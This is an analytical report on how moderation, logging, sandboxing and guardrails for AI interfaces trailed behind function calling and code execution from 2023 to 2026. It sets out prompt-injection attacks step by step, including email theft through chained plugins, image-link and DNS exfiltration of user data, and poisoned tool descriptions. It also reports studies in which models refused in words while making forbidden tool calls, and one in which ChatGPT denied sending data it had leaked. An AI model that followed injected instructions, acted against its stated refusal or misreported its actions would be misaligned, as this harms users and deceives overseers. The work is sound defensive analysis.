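# How safety tooling followed new AI model interfaces, 2023 to 2026

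## What a new model interface changes, and how a safety lag is measured

In its simplest form, a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. What else it can do depends on which inputs the surrounding software gives it and what that software does with its output. An interface primitive is a basic way for a model to take input or act, which a company offers to developers or users as a building block. Since 2023, AI companies have released primitives that let models call functions in other programs, run code, hold spoken conversations, operate a computer through its screen, and connect to outside services through shared protocols.

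The same companies supply safety tooling, which is software that checks what goes into a model and what comes out, keeps records, or limits what the model may do. Much of it dates from a time when people and models exchanged only text. Coverage lag is the time from an interface's first public release to the first release of a named control that covers it. This measure is awkward to apply because somebody has to decide which control counts.

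### Checking typed text

In a text-only interface, a user types a message and the model writes a reply. A second model, called a moderation classifier, scores both texts for each category of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and the developer chooses how the application responds to the scores.

OpenAI opened a free service of this kind on 10 August 2022. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented it to developers as a way to check text with a single request. The same team's technical paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), describes how they replaced the last layer of a small GPT model with eight separate outputs. Five covered broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three covered severe versions (sexual content involving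 minors, hateful threats and graphic violence).

Harmful text is rare in ordinary use. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the user prompts that the team sampled, and hateful threats in 0.017%, so annotators reading random samples would have spent nearly all their time on harmless ones. Instead, the team repeatedly scored a large batch of real traffic with the latest classifier and had annotators label samples with high scores, those with the most uncertain scores, and some random ones. The team then retrained the classifier on those labels before the next round. For the rarest category, this found about 22 times as many harmful samples as random selection did.

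A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 at finding self-harm in OpenAI's own traffic. On this scale, 1 is perfect and a useless classifier scores close to zero on rare categories. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621. All of this data was text, yet moving from public text to the longer prompts that customers wrote was enough to make the classifier nearly worthless at finding self-harm.

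A company about to release a new interface has little real traffic from it, perhaps only what a closed trial produced. Some lag in moderation is therefore understandable, because the training data arrive after the launch. This doesn't justify delays in adding off switches or logs, which need no training data.

Only about 5% of the first classifier's training samples were in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested it on those languages. It also accepted only text. OpenAI's documentation for the older model line, *text-moderation*, lists images, audio and video as unsupported.

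### What falls outside a text check

Function calling, which OpenAI released on 13 June 2023, was an early break with this arrangement. The programmer Simon Willison explained the mechanism that day in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates* (2023). A developer sends the model a description of one or more functions, and the model returns structured data naming the function to call and the values to pass. The developer's own code then runs the function and sends the result back to the model.

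A call that deletes a customer record contains only a function name and a record number, with no violent or hateful words. Whether it does harm depends on whose record it is and who asked for the deletion, which none of the eight categories from 2022 covers.

A model can also refuse a request in its reply while carrying it out through a tool call, so a classifier that receives only the reply would miss the action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models imitation tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, and collected 17,420 usable runs. In one case the model's reply cited data protection rules while its tool calls requested patient records. Even when the standing instructions told the model to verify that each action was authorised, the researchers counted 219 cases in which the model declined the request in its final text but had made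 the forbidden call anyway. The imitation tools returned everything on request, so the count measures what models attempt, not what a well-built hospital system would allow. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a later test with 2,304 prompts, found the same mismatch. In the worst cases, models went ahead with the tool call for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

When a model can run code, a classifier can score a program before it runs but can't score the output, which doesn't exist yet. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could have a model run a program that outputs harmful instructions. The instructions would pass the safeguards in encrypted form and become readable only afterwards.

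Sound reaches a text classifier only as a transcript, which omits tone and the identity of the voice. In a live conversation, the listener may also have heard the words before the transcript is complete. With screen control, the model receives pictures of a screen and returns clicks and keystrokes. A click is a pair of coordinates, and its meaning depends on the button at that position, which may be labeled "cancel" or "pay".

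### Instructions from third parties

The remaining change is in who writes the model's input. In a typed chat, the instructions come from the developer and the user. Once a model reads web pages, emails and tool results, its input also includes text from strangers alongside those instructions. Prompt injection is text in such material that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

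OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example. Someone asks a model to find an apartment that meets certain criteria. A landlord has added a line to one listing that tells AI models to choose that listing whatever the user wants. If the model complies, the user gets a worse recommendation and probably never learns why. The line contains nothing sexual, hateful or violent, so a 2022-style classifier would be unlikely to flag it even if it received the whole page. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved text, so the classifier might never have received the page.

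The term originally referred to attacks by an application's user. Willison (2022) coined it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* for applications that appended the user's words to the developer's instructions and sent both to the model as one string. Greshake and colleagues called attacks by a third party "indirect" prompt injection, and these matter most for interfaces that read or act.

Willison compared the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking the typed text as data, which the database will never execute. Willison hoped for a similar remedy in language models, but said in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. In December 2025 a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who signs as David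 C, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C argues that a language model only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it, so it has no inherent line between data and instructions. Training and filters can make an attack harder, but there may never be a complete fix.

If that is right, nobody will be able to date the end of prompt injection. A safety lag therefore has to be measured to the release of a safeguard that makes the attack less likely to succeed or less harmful when it does, because that release can be dated.

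### Moderation, logging and policy controls

Safety tools do different jobs, and treating them as one category makes a lag look shorter or longer than it was. Moderation judges content or actions, for example by flagging text that promotes self-harm or a web page that seems to contain an injected instruction. Logging records inputs, outputs and which tools the model used. Policy controls are rules and switches, such as a setting that lets a company's administrator turn a feature off for all staff, or a rule that the product can't complete a purchase until the user confirms it.

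Cartagena and Teixeira separated two of these by running every scenario in several modes. In "observe" mode, their software logged each forbidden call and let it proceed. In "enforce" mode, it blocked the call and stripped personal details from what the tools returned. Enforcement reduced the leakage of personal information in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls.

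Logging is still useful because attackers usually need several tries. David C recommends recording tool use partly because failed calls may expose an attack while the attacker is still refining it. His main advice is to limit the system in ways that do not depend on the model's judgement. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not have powers that one would refuse those strangers.

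One product may do all of these jobs. For example, a guardrail (a check outside the main model that can flag or block) might score an action, stop it and log it. If the company added those abilities in different months, each has its own date.

### Five dates

Five dates describe how an interface went from launch to coverage:

- Public release: the first day on which people outside a closed trial could use the interface, even if the company called it a beta.
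- First official warning: the day the company first described the risk in writing.
- First demonstrated attack: the day researchers published an attack that works, without evidence that criminals or spies had used it.
- First dedicated control: the day a named control covering the interface came out.
- Control on by default: the day that control began to run for people who had not asked for it.

Coverage lag is the time between an interface's public release and the first safety control made for it. The default date, when a control is first turned on by default, should also be recorded, because an optional control does nothing for a developer who doesn't know about it. For example, OpenAI's moderation service returns scores only to developers who request them. As of late 2026, it accepts text and images but not audio.

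Suppose a company releases an interface through which a model fills in and submits forms on websites. The interface and its history are invented.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Public release; the launch notes warn that web pages may contain instructions aimed at the model |
| 30 | Administrators get a switch that turns form-filling off for their staff |
| 40 | Researchers publish a working attack |
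| 150 | Submitted forms begin to appear in exportable logs |
| 210 | A classifier can check each form before submission, if the developer turns it on |
| 320 | The classifier runs for everyone unless they turn it off |

The lag is zero if the warning counts as a safety measure, 30 days if measured to the off switch, 150 to the logs, 210 to the optional classifier, and 320 to the classifier becoming the default. Measured from the published attack instead, it is 170 days to the optional classifier and 280 to the default. The company and a critic could therefore honestly report lags as different as 30 and 320 days. Read literally, the definition of coverage lag gives the company's figure, since the switch is a named control and came first. But the switch protects only customers who turn the feature off. The fair way to report this case is to give one lag for each kind of tooling, along with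 the date the classifier became the default.

Computer security researchers have already faced this measurement problem. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to measure how long attackers exploit software flaws before a fix exists, using public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They give every interval exactly one start and one end. If a date is missing, they treat the interval as unavailable or open, never as zero, because a fix may exist even if none is recorded. Only 590 of the flaws had a dated fix. When two events share a date and have no recorded time of day, their order is unknown.

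Their first attempt also went wrong because one data feed had labelled the publication of attack code as exploitation, which contaminated 2,225 of 5,620 dates. Once they relabelled those entries, without changing the calculation, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure dropped from 458 to 86, and the median wait for a fix after exploitation fell from 39.5 days to 10.6. A single misread date would distort a comparison of AI interfaces even more, because there are only a handful to compare.

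Some real cases are hard to fit into this scheme. Greshake and colleagues first published their attacks in February 2023, about four months before function calling was released, and the attacks already covered models that could call other software. Measured from that release, the demonstration has a negative lag. A stricter method would count only an attack on the new interface itself. Either method is defensible if the choice is stated. The warning for function calling had a lag of zero, since OpenAI advised developers on launch day to rely on trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before consequential actions. A warning lag of zero can therefore mean that developers are left to add the safeguards themselves.

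Partial coverage also makes a lag harder to date. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a model that could judge images in six of its thirteen categories. Hate and harassment stayed text-only. September 2024 is therefore the date of the first image coverage, not the date when image coverage caught up with text.

Recent interfaces can also make the average lag look too short, because one that is three months old cannot yet have a measured lag of a year. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of software flaws, handles this by including a flaw in a given time window only if the whole window has passed. Applying the same rule to interfaces would prevent this bias.

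### Missing controls, demonstrated attacks and harm

Suppose that on day 100 the form-filling interface has no classifier. The company's documentation is enough to establish that it hasn't shipped one. This does not show that an attack would succeed, because the model's training or a confirmation step might stop it. The researchers' paper of day 40 shows that an attack can succeed under the conditions they set up. Neither source shows that anyone has lost money or data, which would require a victim and some record of what happened.

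Security agencies routinely distinguish proof that a flaw can be exploited from evidence that attackers have tried to exploit it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Under the criteria in its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, security research or a proof of concept is not enough to list a flaw. Public attack code may make an attack more likely, but it is not evidence that one has occurred. CISA does count failed attempts, including those against decoy machines, so its term "active exploitation" covers more than attacks on real victims. For AI, OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential danger.

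Published demonstrations are an unreliable guide to which attacks are used. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* treats public attack code as a measure of supply and exploitation as a measure of use, and notes that many flaws with public code are never used in attacks, while many attacks rely on unpublished code. The number of demonstrations therefore does not show how many victims there are, and a gap that no researcher has written about may still have victims. As late as November 2025, three years after Willison named prompt injection, OpenAI reported that it had not yet seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers. The reliability of such a statement depends on the provider's logs, because a provider that keeps no record of tool calls is unlikely to notice an attack carried out through them.

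## Function calling and the moderation of tool calls, 2023 to 2026

Take a shop whose support assistant can look up orders and issue refunds. A function call there has five steps:

1. The shop's software sends the model the developer's instructions, the customer's message and a definition of each function. A definition has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which sets out the values the function accepts, such as an order number.
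2. The model returns either an ordinary reply or a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments, which are the values to pass to it.
3. The shop's software runs the function, for example by searching the order database.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model answers the customer or requests another function, and the cycle repeats.

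The customer writes part of the first request and may be hostile. The developer usually writes the function definitions, but another company may have written the description of a function it owns. Function results are easier to overlook. An order record may include a delivery note that anybody could have typed, and once the note is in the conversation, the model's next request depends partly on it. If the note asks for a refund, the model may call the refund function with arguments taken from the note, so the arguments need checking even though the model wrote them.

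Tool use predated function calling. Willison described function calling as a version of ReAct, an existing pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, but with models that OpenAI had trained for it. In August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company added a feature that makes a model's output reliably match the developer's schema. This prevents malformed calls, but a correctly formatted call can still do the wrong thing, such as send a refund to the wrong person.

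### The warning of June 2023

OpenAI released function calling on 13 June 2023 with a warning that output from an untrusted tool could lead the model to take unwanted actions, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. Willison noticed that the announcement described prompt injection without naming it. OpenAI wrote that it was working on the problem and advised developers to rely on trusted tools and ask users for confirmation. This advice left the difficult work to developers. Even a trusted tool can return untrusted text, as when an email tool from a reputable company returns emails that anyone could have sent. A confirmation step works only if the developer has identified the actions that need one and shows the user enough information to judge each request.

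Six months later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) demonstrated the problem in OpenAI's Assistants API, which combined function calling with retrieval from uploaded documents. The researchers got GPT-4 assistants to make arbitrary function calls, including through instructions planted in an uploaded document. They tested only GPT-4 but expected other models to be, if anything, easier to attack. The damage from such a call would depend on what the application's own code allowed. OpenAI moved developers to its newer Responses API and shut down the Assistants API in August 2026.

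### Plugin attacks in spring 2023

The June warning described something that had already happened in ChatGPT. In March 2023 OpenAI had introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT call other companies' services, such as a web page reader or a flight search. On 15 May, Willison (2023) reported the first injection he had seen against a plugin in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. The plugin, which summarised YouTube videos, was vulnerable to instructions that someone had added to the end of a video's transcript.

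Within days, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, demonstrated an attack that stole a user's email. On 19 May, less than four weeks before function calling launched, Willison (2023) wrote in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* that it was the first working proof of concept he had seen for stealing private data through plugins.

Rehberger described the steps in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. The victim asks ChatGPT to visit a web page, which the WebPilot plugin fetches. The page contains instructions to find the victim's latest email, which ChatGPT can do through a plugin from the automation company Zapier. ChatGPT then summarises the email, adds the summary to a web address on the attacker's server and has WebPilot open that address, which sends the summary to the attacker.

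Both plugins worked as designed. WebPilot is supposed to open web pages, and the victim had given the Zapier plugin permission to read email. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. Checking each plugin separately would have found an ordinary email lookup and an ordinary page visit.

The attack also worked outside Rehberger's own set-up. A Tom's Hardware reporter tested it for *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* by adding a hidden request to a copy of one of the site's articles and asking ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarized the article correctly and then, without asking permission, began looking for flights from Seattle to Hawaii.

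Zapier responded quickly by requiring users to confirm such actions. They had to do this where they were logged in to Zapier, because an attacker could have instructed ChatGPT to open any confirmation link in the chat. This protected Zapier's users, but every other plugin maker had to find and fix the problem alone, and Embrace the Red complained that plugin makers had little or no security guidance.

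By 2024 OpenAI had replaced plugins with "actions" in custom versions of ChatGPT. Creators could mark an action as consequential, which meant the user had to approve it. Embrace the Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* welcomed that option but found that the built-in tools were still vulnerable. Rehberger's older demonstrations no longer worked when ChatGPT was browsing, so OpenAI had evidently changed something. But with slightly different wording, a web page could again make ChatGPT generate an image, save false memories about the user or delete all the saved ones, and the memory attacks worked nearly every time.

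### The image-link leak

ChatGPT could also send data out without calling any tool, because its app fetched images automatically. ChatGPT formats its replies in Markdown, which represents an image as a web address inside brackets. When a reply contained an image, the app requested it from the server at that address. An injected instruction could get the model to summarise the conversation and put the summary into an image address on the attacker's server. The app then sent the summary to that server without the user clicking anything.

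Roman Samoilenko noticed this at the end of March 2023, and it was public by 14 April (Willison, 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*). In Samoilenko's version, a malicious website added instructions to any text the victim copied from it, and the victim then had to paste that text into ChatGPT. The image was a single pixel, which made it hard to notice. Plugins removed the need for pasting because they could bring in the instructions from a web page.

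Rehberger had found the leak independently and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. As he recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI told him that displaying images this way was a feature and that it had no plans to change this. In November OpenAI let paying users create custom versions of ChatGPT. According to SecurityWeek, on 12 December Rehberger described one he had built, "The Thief", which tried to persuade users to enter their email address and password and sent these to an outside server.

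About a week later, more than eight months after Rehberger's report, OpenAI began to restrict the leak. ChatGPT's web app now checked with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying it. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that this check ran inside the web app, so each mobile app needed its own, and the iPhone app still had none. The check also let through some addresses on Rehberger's server. He tried one address for each of 36 letters and digits, and nine loaded, which was enough to send out the word "hi" one letter at a time. An attacker could therefore still send out some text, though slowly and fairly conspicuously.

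Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" because OpenAI had not blocked images from outside domains outright, and he expected someone to get data past the check. The security company Tenable (2025) later reported a way around the check that was still unresolved when the advisory came out. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven weaknesses present with GPT-5, including ways to extract a user's memories and chat history.

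OpenAI later offered a blunter control, Lockdown Mode, which restricts live browsing, file downloads, some images from the web and other features that connect to the network. According to OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026), it became available to every logged-in user on 4 June 2026. It limits the routes by which data can leave, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. It is optional and disables much of what makes ChatGPT useful, so most people will presumably leave it off.

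### How moderation reached tool calls

OpenAI's moderation service developed separately from function calling. The upgrade of 26 September 2024 added support for images and two new categories for text. Both categories cover advice on how to commit illicit acts, such as instructions for shoplifting, but a model can commit such an act through a tool without giving any advice.

Since 4 June 2026, developers have been able to add a moderation setting to a generation request and receive scores for the input and output along with the reply. Previously, they had to send text to the moderation service separately. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Moderation* guide specified that the scores cover tool-call arguments and tool outputs when they appear in the conversation, but not tool names, tool descriptions or schemas. OpenAI still excluded these in late November.

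| Date | What OpenAI released | Days after function calling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2024 | Image moderation and text categories for illicit advice | 471 |
| 4 June 2026 | Moderation scores inside a generation request | 1,087 |
| 3 September 2026 | Monitoring of agents that use GPT-6 Astra | 1,178 |
| 30 October 2026 | Optional review of tool requests before they run | 1,235 |

Nearly three years is a long lag, but developers could moderate tool calls from the first day of function calling by copying the arguments into the moderation service, which accepts any text. A built-in way to do this and a written statement of what it covers arrived in 2026, so I would count June 2026 as the date official coverage began.

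The scores don't block anything. OpenAI tells developers that the model generates normally and that they should review the results before showing the output or acting on it. If the developer's own software runs the function, it can wait for the scores first. Tools that OpenAI runs while producing the response, such as web search, would finish before the scores arrived. An application that displays a reply as the model writes it also gets no scores until the reply is complete. If the check fails, the response contains an error in place of a score, which a carelessly written application might treat as a pass.

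In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that the feature doesn't stop a flagged input from running and might give people false confidence. A reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, confirmed that flagged inputs still run and recommended using the separate moderation service to screen users' messages first. Another developer liked the feature for chained operations, where one model's output becomes the next one's input and checking each step separately is a nuisance.

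Two later releases come closer to judging actions. With GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks for problems while an agent works and can raise an alert or stop the conversation. OpenAI listed this among the changes to consider when switching to the model and mentioned no setting to turn it on, so it probably runs by default. The agent doesn't wait for these checks, so a harmful call could finish first. In the review released on 30 October, a second model approves or denies supported tool requests before they run, based on the conversation's intent and the risk. Developers have to turn it on and pay for the extra usage, and it is available only for eligible projects in the Agents API, a service for running agents that was then in public beta.

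### Unscreened descriptions and injected instructions

A model uses tool descriptions to choose which function to call and what data to pass. A weather tool's description could contain an instruction to include the user's recent messages in every call. The call would go to a tool the developer had approved, and OpenAI's moderation, which skips tool descriptions, would not check the instruction.

This matters little to a developer who wrote all the tool descriptions, but more when they come from outside. Since May 2025, OpenAI's Responses API has been able to use tools from remote servers through the Model Context Protocol. Researchers have attacked models that use this protocol with poisoned tool descriptions.

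Extending moderation to descriptions would not solve the problem, because none of the service's thirteen categories covers prompt injection. The web page in Rehberger's attack, like the landlord's line in the apartment listing, contained nothing that a harm classifier is built to flag.

False positives are also likely. Moderation may flag a note about a patient's self-harm that a hospital's records tool returns to a doctor who needs it, and OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. For images, the service returns a score of 0 in the categories it checks only in text, which a developer could mistake for a clean result.

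Moderating tool calls is still useful for catching harmful content, which the classifier was built to find. For example, it can catch a threat in the arguments of a call that sends a message, or sexual material in a search result that will be shown to a child.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that general safety classifiers do badly against injection. The study combined 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker instructions planted in tool results. Without protection, an agent using the open model Qwen3-32B carried out the attacker's action in 99.5% of cases. It still did so in 78.1% of cases when given the verdicts of Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an open safety model from OpenAI, the rate fell to 35.8%, but the agent completed only 24.7% of the users' original tasks.

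That comparison did not include OpenAI's moderation service, so the service's rate is unknown. The comparison used simulated tools and crude attacks that openly told the model to ignore its previous instructions. A classifier that misses those attacks would probably do no better against an instruction disguised as an ordinary delivery note.

### Checking the action

An alternative is to judge the call itself. Yang (2026) argues in *AgentTrust* that content moderators such as Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, do not assess actions. They classify a command that deletes every file based on the surrounding text, although the important fact is that the deletion is irreversible. Attackers can also evade simple rules by storing part of a command under another name.

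AgentTrust first rewrites commands to remove such disguises and then applies 170 rules. It also looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding text and then sending data to a website. Each step can be innocent, but together they look like theft. Users can turn on a model that judges cases the rules leave unclear.

The system gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios but the right risk level in only 73.7%. It scored 96.7% on another 630, but Yang had already patched the rules by then and does not present the result as a test on unseen cases. The scores show that rules can sort known kinds of dangerous commands. Because the software is open source, an attacker could read the rules, and the scores don't show how well the rules would work in that case. They also don't show that a content moderator would have done worse on the same scenarios.

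In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) directly compared checks on text with checks on actions. They gave four models 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators had agreed on which actions were safe. Each model went through every scenario four times: with no check, with a check on its written reply, with a check on the proposed call before it ran, and with that check on the call plus a chance to revise the plan. The table gives the percentage of unsafe tool executions.

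| Check | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Written reply | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Proposed call | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Proposed call, with revision | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

The paper emphasises the fall from 10.6% to 7.1%, a reduction of a third that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). The relevant comparison here is between checking the reply (8.1%) and checking the call (7.7%), a difference well within chance (p = 0.744). The experiment is therefore good evidence that checking calls is better than no check, but almost no evidence that it is better overall than checking text.

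The averages combine models that differed widely. For Claude, checking the reply worked much better than checking the call because, Verma and colleagues explain, when Claude refuses in writing it usually doesn't make the call either. Replies from GPT-5.2 and Gemini were poor predictors of their actions. GPT-5.3 had the most unsafe executions under every check, although it had done better than GPT-5.2 in the team's separate test of written answers. A developer who switches models may therefore need to switch guardrails too.

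In 1,600 unguarded runs, Verma and colleagues saw only one case of a model refusing in words while making the forbidden call, which conflicts with what Cartagena and Teixeira found in *Mind the GAP*. Verma and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more consistent, that their own scenarios may have been less subtle, or that their own definition may have been stricter. It isn't clear from the evidence which explanation is right. Most of the unsafe calls in their test came without any refusal.

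The three researchers work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, and a model assigned the scores. They acknowledge that the model may have systematic biases and that nobody has yet compared its scores with human experts' judgement. They also report that the checks did not reduce task completion, which stayed at about 70%, but one chart caption gives 34–38%, and they don't reconcile the figures.

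*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses rules instead of a model's judgement to decide whether a tool call may run. The rules express a company's policy in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Before a call runs, software tests it against the rules, using facts from the company's database and a record of earlier events. In the paper's retail example, a tool result contains injected text instructing the agent to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card. The software blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on the customer's account. The injected text can't change either fact. If the software can't find the information it needs, it denies the call.

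On a set of customer service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and guarded agents made none. The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the guard enforces the same policy that defines which calls count as forbidden. A model acting as judge, which could also consider requirements outside the Lean rules, flagged 6.5% of guarded episodes when the agents got an explanation for each denial, compared with 9.7% of unguarded ones. The judge is imperfect, but the remaining flags may reflect requirements missing from the rules, which a proof that the software follows those rules can't detect.

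On a second benchmark, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of injection through outside material from 22.3% to 3.8%. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had allowed the agents to read records but not to change anything, so any task that required a change was bound to fail. In telecommunications, where the harmless tasks needed no changes, success on them stayed the same. The results give little evidence of how well LeanGuard would separate good changes from bad ones in a business that allows both. All the agents used fairly small Qwen models, with at most 27 billion parameters.

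Guardrails often look effective because they block too much. When Sun and colleagues attached a classifier called TS-Guard to the Qwen3-32B agent, attacks in tool results succeeded only 4.2% of the time, but the agent refused in 94.6% of cases and completed just 0.6% of users' tasks. The researchers' own classifier can prompt the agent to revise its plan and drop only the harmful part. With it, 6.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 61.6% of tasks. The extra checking raised the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, a delay users would notice in a conversation.

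Some checks on tool calls have purposes other than security. The failures in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) are mostly mistakes, such as skipping a required tool or leaving out a customer number. The paper's three guardrails corrected 19.9% of failures and wrongly intervened in 0.5% of cases. Most of the 580 scenarios contain no attack, and injection is only one of five kinds of difficulty in the rest, so the 19.9% does not measure the share of attacks stopped.

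A finished guardrail may not be ready for a particular model. Sun and colleagues compared their system with ToolSafe, the framework that TS-Guard comes from, on three of their four models, but report no ToolSafe results for the fourth, GPT-5.1. TS-Guard did work with GPT-5.1 when they connected it through their own framework, so the obstacle was probably in the software that links the classifier to the agent. That software may need to be adapted each time a model's interface changes.

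## Code execution, from hosted sandboxes to the user's own machine, 2023 to 2026

With function calling, the developer's software carries out the model's requests. In Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT feature from 2023, the model writes a Python program, OpenAI runs it on its own servers, and the model reads the output. A user can upload a spreadsheet, for example, and get a chart back. Because the model writes its own programs, it is no longer restricted to the functions a developer has defined.

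### A sandbox from the first day

OpenAI gave a small group of users access to Code Interpreter in March 2023. On 6 July it announced, in a post that Search Engine Journal reproduced, that all ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get the tool over the next week. They had to turn it on in their settings.

The feature launched with a sandbox. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT Plugins*, described a firewalled environment with temporary disk space, a cap on each session's resources and no internet access for the code. OpenAI acknowledged that blocking internet access made the tool less useful but thought it was the right tradeoff to start with. The coverage lag, measured to the sandbox, was zero, and the sandbox protected everyone who used the feature.

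The sandbox probably arrived so early because the technique was old and needed no training data. Anthropic runs code from its Claude chat service in gVisor, an existing isolation system. *How we contain Claude across products* notes that engineers had been hardening gVisor against capable attackers since long before AI agents existed. Anthropic's most serious failure, however, was in a component it had built itself.

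### What the sandbox left open

A program in the sandbox can delete only temporary copies of files, and it can't reach a website to attack it. But these limits applied only to the code, and ChatGPT had other ways to reach the web. Rehberger found that if a user pasted the address of a malicious page into a chat, an attacker could steal files the user had uploaded, including any passwords in them. Tom's Hardware confirmed the attack, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's Python code writer has a major security hole*. Since the code had no internet access, the data presumably left through one of ChatGPT's own features, as in the image-link leak.

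The sandbox also separated users from each other, but it did not separate one user's GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT. If someone uploaded bank records to ChatGPT and then tried a stranger's GPT, that GPT could read and overwrite the records. Rehberger reported this in early November 2023. OpenAI confirmed the problem but did not answer later questions about its status, so he published after more than 90 days. OpenAI fixed the problem in May 2024, according to Embrace the Red. In the meantime, it had turned Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs.

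By January 2026, ChatGPT's sandbox could also run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and programs in ten more languages, install software packages through an OpenAI proxy, and download files from the web, as Willison found in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (2026). He could find no documentation for any of this. An interface can therefore grow well beyond what its makers first secured without a new launch date, which makes it hard to measure how far safety tooling lags behind.

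Willison tried to make the download tool leak data by putting private text into a web address, but the tool rejected any address that had not already appeared in the conversation. He thought the design was probably safe but wondered how it would do against an experienced security researcher. Data could still leak through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses.

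Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains how conversations could leak from ChatGPT's code sandbox. OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from the sandbox but still let code look up domain names. Whoever controls a domain can see lookups of names within it. Code in the sandbox could therefore send an attacker a fragment of a conversation by including it in a name within the attacker's domain and looking that name up. The replies could carry commands back, so the attacker could also operate the sandbox remotely.

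The leak started only if a victim pasted in a malicious prompt or opened a malicious GPT. Check Point built a GPT that posed as a personal doctor and gave it laboratory results containing a patient's name. The researchers' server received the name and the medical assessment, but when asked directly, ChatGPT replied that it had not sent the data anywhere.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point published its findings on 30 March, but did not say when it had reported the problem to OpenAI or how long the channel had been open. It demonstrated the attack but reported no real victims.

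### Tests and classifiers for code abuse

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), published on 18 April 2024, about nine months after Code Interpreter's general release, tested whether models would help a user attack the sandbox. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), the test set had 500 prompts in five categories, including attempts to escape the container, the isolated environment in which the code runs. One prompt asks the model to write and run a program that formats the host machine's hard drive. The tested models complied with 13% to 47% of the requests, as judged by a second model. These figures measure willingness, since a model could agree to every request and still fail to escape a good sandbox.

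Meta, where the CyberSecEval team worked, added a "Code Interpreter Abuse" category to its Llama Guard 3 classifier in July 2024 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), about a year after Code Interpreter's general release. The category covers abuse such as denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until it stops working.

Meta has published little evidence of how well the new category worked. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested Llama Guard with an older category for non-violent crimes. When Llama Guard checked both requests and replies, it roughly halved the rate at which two Llama 3 models helped with cyberattacks. It also refused 10% of harmless borderline requests, compared with 2% when it checked only replies.

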